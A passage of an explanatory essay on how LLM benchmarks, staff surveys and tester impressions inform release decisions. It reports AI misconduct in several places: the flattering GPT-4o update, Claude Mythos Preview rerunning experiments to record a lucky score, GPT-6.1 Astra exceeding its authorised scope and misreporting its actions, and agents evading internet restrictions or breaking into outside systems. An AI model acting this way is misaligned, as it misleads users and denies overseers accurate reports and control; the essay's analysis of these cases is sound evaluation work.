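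LMArena points out that an LLM judged the answers on a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much on the real Arena. The gains may also reflect real improvement. Training on Arena conversations may make a model better at conversation, and there is little reason to expect it to improve the model's general knowledge. A second chat test, with prompts from people who don't use Arena, would have shown whether the model had become a better assistant or only better at ArenaHard.

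### Training on the kind of task tested

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test. It might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions, or choose web pages on similar subjects. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way of doing this openly. A program represents benchmark examples and a sample of documents as points in the same mathematical space, then scores each document by its closeness to the examples. A classifier trained to predict these scores ranks the rest of the collection, which may contain billions of documents. Developers can then pre-train a model on the highest-ranked documents.

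Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried to find out how much such preparation affects comparisons between models. They studied 56 models that had been through pre-training only, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to pre-train it, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

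The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already had plenty of similar training.

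Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the advantage themselves. They gave extra training to copies of older models, and the copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The difference almost disappeared when both groups received further training.

To distinguish practice from memorised answers, the researchers used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this scoring, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones. When the researchers instead listed the four possible answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models were well ahead. The questions were the same in both versions, so memorising them would not easily explain the difference. The newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice tests.

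Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this kind of preparation cheating. Whether it spoils the test depends on what people want the model to do. Few users need an assistant to choose among four listed answers, so practising that raises the MMLU score without helping them much. But a model that has practised school mathematics may be a better tutor, and a parent choosing one has no reason to mind how it improved. The score misleads people who take it as a sign of a more general ability, such as reasoning, or of a better pre-training method.

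Newer work has found something similar in models trained to reason. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, with versions that other researchers had trained further on mathematics. The published scores of those versions were 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model briefly in two stages:

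1. The model practises on a single problem whose answer is known, which teaches it the format.
2. It answers the benchmark's own questions many times and receives a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. It never sees the correct answers.

After this, the average difference almost vanished, though one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead. To check that the models weren't merely adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained on half of one benchmark and tested on the other half, and the two scores were almost the same.

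Wang and Heckel infer that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their second stage may instead have taught the original model some of what the others had already learned, in which case the gains were real but took little training to achieve. Either way, the original model gives worse answers until it gets the extra training. The experiments used small models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

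### A pelican riding a bicycle

Informal tests also become targets once enough people know about them. The programmer Simon Willison asks every major new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which requires the model to write code that describes the picture. The results have become so popular that people regularly ask him whether AI companies train for the test.

Willison (2025) argues in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a company that did so would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and see that those drawings looked worse. He also quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who denies that the company optimises for such drawings.

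Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check systematically in July. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 requests, and gave each request three times to each of seven models from different companies. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated each of the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low ranks are only weak evidence, because a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat, and a bicycle is certainly harder than a skateboard. Castillo therefore used a regression to estimate how much better each model did than the others on pelicans, on bicycles, and on the two together, after allowing for the difficulty of each combination and each model's general drawing ability.

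None of the seven models was significantly better at drawing pelicans or at the combination of a pelican on a bicycle. The largest boost for the combination was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better on bicycles (0.27 points, p = 0.022), but chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 estimates. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, but so did 20 of the 21 drawings of an antelope on a scooter, which suggests that the direction isn't specific to the pelican prompt.

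The study could easily have missed a small boost. With only three drawings of each combination per model, the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way. With a margin that wide, a real boost of 0.3 points would be statistically significant only about one time in six.

The regression also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on drawings in general, because that would improve all 48 combinations and be treated as general drawing ability. Castillo notes that Google openly works on SVG drawing. The regression would also miss a boost that all seven companies had given their models equally, because it compares each model with the average of the seven. The only evidence against such a boost is the low overall rank of the pelican on a bicycle.

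Willison's threat to try other animals therefore deters companies from training on one famous picture, but not from training on drawings broadly. Broad training is good for anyone who wants an SVG, but some people treat the pelican as a quick sign of a model's overall capability, and they would be misled if only its drawing had improved.

Keeping a prompt secret stops a developer from training on that exact request, but not from training the model to use a style that makes a good first impression, such as the bulleted lists that Willison thinks appeal to Arena's voters. A model trained to please those voters may also do well in thousands of private vibe checks, even though the developer has never seen the prompts.

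### Why rankings can survive when scores fall

Researchers worried about overfitted benchmarks long before LLMs. For almost a decade, people who built image classifiers repeatedly tested them on the same public pictures and kept the changes that helped. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked how much harm this had done. They made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two popular collections of labelled pictures, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Then they ran old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

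Scores fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The table shows four of the ImageNet models.

| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

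Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: the effect of adapting models to the original test, a difference between the two pools of pictures, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance had too little effect to matter. If adaptation had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most points, since their designers had seen more results on the original pictures. Later models instead lost fewer, and each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The researchers conclude that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet test, scores returned almost to their original level.

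Picking lucky models did so little damage partly because these tests are large. A model that gets 80% of 10,000 pictures right has a standard error of 0.4 points, so even the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 1.3 points above its true accuracy. The AIME, a mathematics exam that many LLM developers use as a benchmark, has only 30 questions each year. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 points, and the highest-scoring of just ten equally good models could score 14 points above its true accuracy if their errors were independent.

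Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who studied training on the test task, uses results like these to defend benchmarks. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints. Statistical theory called for locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed over them. The competition still produced real progress, and Hardt's explanation is that models' rankings carry over to new data even though their scores don't. Researchers built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web pictures meant to resemble ImageNet only in size, and retrained the main models of the ImageNet era on it. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

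### Whether rankings of language models are as stable

Hardt doubts that this defence extends to LLMs as people now test them. The image models he discusses were trained on the same images, so their scores reflected differences in design. LLM developers use different and often secret training data, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on the task.

Combining tasks into one ranking causes a further problem, which Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models join, and they come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

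*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 LLMs on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55.

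When the researchers gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, the average agreement between rankings rose to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the disagreement between rankings therefore seems to come from uneven preparation, as Hardt suspected.

This is a harder test than Recht and colleagues' because it compares different tasks rather than two versions of one task. Wang and Heckel's results include a comparison that is closer to two versions of one task. Without extra training, open models ranked in much the same order on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, a mathematics test with a similar format, but in quite a different order on MathQA, which uses a different format. So for these models, rankings seem to change much less when the questions change than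 when the task does.

Giving every model the same extra training before testing restores the agreement, but the tests then measure what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential. That is useful to a company that plans to train an open model on its own data. But somebody who opens ChatGPT gets the model as it is, and the researchers accept that testing models without extra training is still useful for judging which are ready to use. Their evidence is limited to models of up to 14 billion parameters and comes mostly from multiple-choice tests.

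The method helps little with conduct. A developer choosing between two versions of its model may want to know which one gives in more readily when users argue. Training both to stand firm before the test would remove that difference.

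## How developers decide when scores and impressions conflict

When a model scores well but experienced testers have doubts, its developer has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It released the update, withdrew it within days and later called the release a mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into a single model and then evaluates that model for release. This update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened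 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably made things worse by favouring agreeable answers. Memory increased the sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

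Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered whether these doubts alone were reason enough to hold the update back, but decided to launch because users in the A/B tests had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

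In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, on 2 May, it admitted that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other checks. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look ...". It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some users try certain models early and comment on them.

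Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is fair, but the testers had given OpenAI little to act on. They said the model felt "slightly off", which could mean almost anything. If they had said "it agrees with me when I'm wrong", the team would have known what to check. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and a vague warning seems clearer in hindsight. The A/B results were also a kind of impression, so by relying on them OpenAI gave more weight to users' quick reactions than to the doubts of a few people who had spent much longer with the model.

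### Weighing a vague warning

Some invented numbers help to show when a warning like this should delay a launch. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious hidden fault. Faulty updates get good metrics 80% of the time and sound ones 95% of the time. Testers flag 60% of faulty updates as "off", and 15% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the developer could then expect these results:

| Updates | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
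|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Good metrics | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Good metrics and a tester's flag | 48 | 128 | 27% |

An update with good metrics and a flag is still probably sound. Whether to delay it depends on the costs. Let B be the cost of launching a faulty update instead of holding it back, D the cost of delaying a sound one, and p the chance of a fault. Delay is cheaper on average if

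p × B > (1 − p) × D

which means that B/D must be greater than (1 − p)/p. With p at 27%, delay is right if a bad launch costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a needless delay. Without any information from testers, p would be 8.6% and a bad launch would have to cost 10.7 times as much. The flag therefore changes the decision whenever the true ratio lies between those two figures.

OpenAI's ratio was probably well above 2.7. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice, and a needless delay would only have kept them on the previous version for longer. OpenAI knew it could limit the harm by withdrawing a bad update within days, which favoured launching. But withdrawing the update didn't help anyone who had already quit their job because ChatGPT encouraged them.

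Whether to delay also depends on how often testers raise false alarms. If they flag half of all sound updates, a flag raises the chance of a fault only from 8.6% to about 10%, and delaying is right only if a bad launch would do at least about nine times as much harm as a needless delay. A developer can learn this false-alarm rate only by recording testers' verdicts on every release, including the ones that go well.

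In this example, good scores barely lower the chance of a fault because faulty updates usually score well too. If the fault had no effect on the metrics, faulty and sound updates would pass equally often, and the chance would stay at 10% however high the scores were.

A test aimed at the fault would be far more informative. Suppose the developer responds to the flag by spending a few days on a sycophancy test that 10% of faulty updates and 95% of sound ones would pass. If the update passes, the chance of a fault falls from 27% to about 4%, and the developer may reasonably overrule the testers. If it fails, the chance rises to 87%. A vague flag may therefore be more useful as a reason to investigate than as a veto. But it is hard to know what to test for. Testers' complaints about tone might have led OpenAI to write a test of tone, which a sycophantic model could have passed.

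### Signals that are not independent

The calculation assumes that testers' chances of flagging a faulty update, or a sound one, don't depend on its metrics. That may be wrong in either direction. If metrics and testers both catch the obvious faults, any fault that the metrics miss will also be harder for testers to notice. If testers flag only 45% of the faulty updates with good metrics, instead of 60%, the chance that a flagged update with good metrics is faulty falls to 22%.

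Alternatively, testers who have seen the good scores may keep small doubts to themselves. If, among updates with good scores, they flag only 40% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, a flagged update has a 43% chance of being faulty. A manager should take each objection from these testers more seriously, though they raise fewer.

Two flags from testers who worked separately would raise the chance of a fault to 60%. If the second tester objected only after hearing the first one's opinion, the chance would stay near 27%. OpenAI mentions "some" testers but doesn't say whether they formed their views separately.

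Several metrics can also miss the same fault. If ten metrics are independent and each is as informative as the set in the example, good results on all ten would cut the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If all ten miss the fault for the same reason, the chance falls only to 8.6%, the same as after one good result.

The A/B tests of GPT-4o were even more closely tied to the fault. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, which its A/B tests count among other things. The model would probably do well on that count whether or not it had become sycophantic, and sycophancy might even help. If 10% of updates are faulty, and 98% of faulty updates and 95% of sound ones do well in an A/B test, a good result slightly raises the chance of a fault, to 10.3%. The user approval that persuaded OpenAI to launch may have been no evidence against sycophancy.

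### Asking the staff

Scores can also stop being informative because a model passes all the tests. This has happened to Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds that call for stronger precautions. Until early 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic worried that a model with this ability could speed up AI development so much that the company could not assess the risks in time.

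Anthropic gave models short research tasks to show that they were below the threshold for replacing a researcher. Failing was good evidence of this, because a model that cannot do a day's work on a well-defined problem cannot do the whole job. Passing was much weaker evidence that a model could replace a researcher, because the job also involves weeks of vague, shifting work with other people. Once models began to pass, the tasks could no longer rule this ability out, and Anthropic increasingly relied on asking its staff.

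| Model | Staff surveyed | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 18 of the heaviest users of Claude Code | None believed it could fully automate an entry-level research job |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, in a wider range of roles | 2 thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, 3 thought this likely within three months, 11 thought it unlikely |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 thought it already could, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

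For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the survey to supplement benchmark results that it said had "just barely" reached the thresholds set in advance. For Opus 4.6, it based the decision mainly on the survey. One remaining task, speeding up a piece of code, shows how little could be decided from the scores. With Anthropic's standard setup, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster, just short of the 200 times that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. With an experimental setup, the same model made it 427 times faster, well beyond the 300 times that Anthropic equates with forty hours.

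Anthropic contacted the five people who had put the chance of Opus 4.6 replacing a researcher within three months above 50%. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore gave the final result as 0 of 16, and described its case as weaker than for any earlier model.

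METR's outside review of this evidence, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that the lowest answer available on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero, so sixteen such answers would be compatible with a substantial risk.

METR also thought the questionnaire might have steered people towards low answers. Its opening described the survey as one of the main inputs to the decision, and it introduced the key question as one about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Even neutral conversations could only have lowered the count, because nobody asked the other eleven whether they had also misunderstood the question. METR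 had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR objected to the claim that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly said the chance was below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim.

METR had another reason for doubt because programmers in its own trial felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what that model might do with better tools. Even staff who use a model all day get no feedback on what it could do after three months of improvements. The 16 people estimated that Opus 4.6 increased their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Some of this spread must reflect differences in their work, but it also suggests that they had no common way of judging.

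METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations, and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.)

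The survey mattered less to the release than this dispute suggests. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic could still have released it, but would have needed a level of security it already had in place and a written case that the model's own goals posed no unacceptable risk. Anthropic decided to prepare that case anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. In terms of the earlier calculation, a developer can take a precaution without first settling that question when the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm a mistake could do.

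### From a survey to one person's judgement

Anthropic did not follow up with the five people who gave Mythos Preview at least a 50% chance, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again. They made up 28% of the 18 respondents, almost the same share as in the first answers about Opus 4.6 (five of 16, or 31%), even though Anthropic considers Mythos Preview a much more capable model. The samples are tiny and the two groups may not have been comparable, but a survey whose results barely change after a large jump in ability is a poor way to tell when a model crosses a threshold.

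Anthropic wrote that the survey results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objects that this is the wrong standard, because the results also seem consistent with its being one. (This paraphrase corrects an extra "not" in his post, which a commenter pointed out.) The objection is sound, because a survey is evidence that a model has not crossed a threshold only if staff would be less likely to give the same answers about a model that had.

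However, this decision rested less on the survey than on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of such decisions. Anthropic had rewritten the threshold, which now required a model to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling its pace. After talking to employees and watching how research was going, the officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing these people. Anthropic calls this judgement well informed but concedes that its basis is hard to explain to others.

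Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes to give outsiders some idea of that basis. In one, after speeding up a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast run as a new best. A person reading the log can see that this is bad research, but it would have improved the score on a benchmark that recorded only the fastest time. The examples show that the model had faults no competent researcher should have. But Anthropic picked them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, and they don't show how often such faults occurred or how much work the model did well.

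Anthropic also has to judge whether AI is speeding up research without replacing anyone. METR had criticised the earlier report for neglecting this possibility. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. In the case of Mythos Preview, Anthropic replied that narrow skills would have to be extreme to have such an effect, and that staff would readily notice them. This is plausible, but it again depends on what staff notice. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models' benchmark scores were rising, and found that Mythos Preview was above the previous trend. It attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research, and concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July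 2026.

Developers could make staff surveys more informative with little effort. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1%" or a space to enter any percentage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes regular surveys with separate questions for different kinds of work, such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Repeated surveys could show changes over time even if people overestimate how much AI helps them, as long as they do so by about the same amount each time. None of this would correct errors that staff share, and colleagues who use the same tools and hear the same discussions are likely to share some.

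Expert judgement can also take a more controlled form. In Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk, Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of automated biology tasks. But in a trial that measured how much the model helped people, participants did slightly worse with Opus 4.6 and made slightly more critical errors. The trial scored participants' work rather than how helpful the model seemed, and Anthropic gave it more weight than the automated scores. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, though less clearly than it would have liked.

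### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which other outlets used as the basis for their reports. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

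OpenAI's evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from internal tests in which the model behaved worse than its predecessor. In some tests, it continued with a task without asking the user's permission or gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports worse results in two safety evaluations without naming them, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions "key safety metrics". None of these reports gives a score or explains how OpenAI set its standard for passing, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence was or whether testers' impressions also influenced the decision.

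The decision was not a response to OpenAI's most recent security incident. Eight days before the news, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, but OpenAI said this was a different model, according to Mint.

The conflict over GPT-6.1 Astra was mainly between two kinds of measured behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had got better at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to continue when it should ask first. Jain described the right balance as difficult to find. Tests can measure both changes, but developers still have to decide how many more unauthorised actions they would accept for a given gain in persistence.

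The circumstances had also made a bad launch more damaging. Since July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. According to Asianet Newsable, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A delay also had a downside, because the company's annual developer conference was a day away. The same test results might have led to a different decision a year earlier.

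In 2026 OpenAI shelved a major model partly because the model misreported its own actions. This is partial evidence that OpenAI kept its promise of May 2025, when it generally did not block launches over tests for deception. But OpenAI had also promised to act on qualitative signals when the metrics look good, and this case doesn't show whether it would, because the model's safety tests looked bad. Finding out would take another update like the one to GPT-4o, with good scores, satisfied users and a few testers who feel that something is wrong, and the public might never hear of such an update if OpenAI held it back.

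## Whether the target is fixed before anyone tests for it

OpenAI called releasing the flattering GPT-4o update a mistake even though the update had tested well and users liked it, so OpenAI must have been judging it by some other standard. Writing the target as an average of u(x, M(x)) over real use also assumes such a standard, because u assigns a definite value to every response, including responses to messages nobody has sent yet.

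Two views differ on where those values come from. On the discovery view, they exist before anyone runs a test, and a test can measure them incorrectly. On the decision view, developers partly settle what they want by looking at outputs. Until they do, u is undefined in places, and a test score there has no true value to estimate, however many items the test contains.

### Arguments for discovery and for decision

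The GPT-4o update seems to favour the discovery view. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the update's sycophancy went against OpenAI's existing behaviour specification. Good test results didn't change what OpenAI wanted. But a defender of the decision view can accept this, because writing the specification was itself a decision. The example shows that part of the target was fixed before the tests, but not that all of it was.

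A better argument is that people can want something without knowing its details. A town that orders a safe bridge hasn't decided how thick the bolts should be, but bolts that are too thin are wrong from the day the builders fit them. Similarly, a developer that wants its model to give good advice has chosen a target whose details depend on the world. If a user asks the model whether to resign, for example, good advice depends partly on whether the user could still pay the rent, and the developer's opinions don't change that.

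The decision view is most plausible where good advisers differ. One careers adviser might press a client hard while another states the risks only once, and neither is necessarily making a mistake. Wanting a model to give "good advice" therefore doesn't determine how hard it should press. If nobody at the company has thought about this, staff will have to decide what they want when a manager asks them.

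The usual theory of benchmarks assumes that the target is fixed before anyone tests for it. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, a model's expected error is the average discrepancy between its predictions and the correct labels across all the cases it could meet. That works for handwritten digits, because each writer had a particular digit in mind. Applied to advice, it assumes that every possible conversation already has a correct label. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract qualities have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. Those who think the target is there to be discovered can reply that the centre of the Sun has a temperature even though nobody can directly observe it. But physicists can say what would make a claim about that temperature true, and developers can't always do the same for a claim about how hard a model should press its advice.

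### People who changed their criteria while grading

The main evidence for the decision view comes from watching people grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners who had built products with LLMs to write automatic checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

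The participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria and asks the user to grade outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, it writes several candidate checks and keeps the one that best matches the user's grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Seven started with the criteria, and two chose to grade some outputs first.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, a pattern that Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier marks, while one twice marked an output as bad only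 to be consistent with previous marks. Even the two who graded first kept refining their criteria.

Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, since people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs. That is a lot to infer from nine people in sessions of about an hour. The researchers also supplied the task, and only three participants changed the prompt. The participants may therefore have had fewer settled wishes about the task than a team that has worked on its own product for a year.

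The study was too short to test whether participants would eventually have settled on stable criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because participants were adapting their criteria to what this particular model did, and a new model would prompt new changes. They compare grading to the law, in which courts never finish working out what a standard means because new cases keep arriving.

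Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers to each request and could refine or add to their criteria.

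All the groups added criteria after reading the answers. The dietitians had written none about whether an answer was easy to understand, and then added an average of 4.2 each. One added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling after a model had recommended them. Participants also began to require things that the answers did well. After one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say this right away.

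Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or closer to overfitting, where people fit their standards too closely to the few answers they have seen. Their design can't separate the two, or show how much reading the answers mattered. The researchers invited everyone to revise their criteria, and people might have thought of more on a second attempt without reading any answers.

Other studies suggest that most changes are small. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 people at one company used a similar tool. They often made their criteria more specific, though some made them broader. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), four participants added a few criteria while checking individual cases. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who helped to write criteria for a chatbot and then tried it. They found usability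 problems, but their criteria needed no major structural changes, perhaps because these experts had spent longer on them than Shankar's participants had.

### Finding a standard or making one

Someone who thinks the target exists before anyone tests for it can accept all these observations. People who revise their criteria may be getting better at describing a target that hasn't changed, just as a surveyor who redraws a coastline after a second visit improves the map of the same coast.

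One of the additions in *Who's Keeping Score?* fits this reply well. A participant scoring medical cases had a criterion for blood loss, and added one for age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for a child than for an adult. This was already true before the participant noticed it, so the old criteria were wrong. The dietitian who banned two more diets had probably made a discovery too, since she is unlikely to have approved of them before.

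The reply is less convincing for a disagreement in Shankar and colleagues' study. One participant wanted the model to ignore anything that appeared as a hashtag, so that "#Nike" would not count as a mention of Nike. Another wanted the model to list Nike but leave out the symbol. Both had a criterion against hashtags, and EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second participant's grades. More facts about the tweets wouldn't show which participant was right. Knowing what the list was for might, but the task didn't include a purpose, so the participants had to choose.

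People sometimes revise a criterion to suit what the model can do, rather than because they have discovered what they want or freely chosen something new. The participants who went from requiring only proper nouns to requiring mostly proper nouns may have realised that a stray common noun does no harm, or they may have lowered the standard to one the model could meet. They would give the same marks in either case, so a developer would have to ask them why they changed the requirement.

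People may also mark the same work differently on different occasions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. They weren't told that one human-written idea appeared both times. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a 0 to 10 scale (95% range −0.12 to 1.01), so the rise may be due to chance.

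Individual scores were much less stable. The correlation-like measure of agreement between a person's two scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. The standard error of a single score was about 1.6 points. A difference between two scores therefore has a 95% margin of

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

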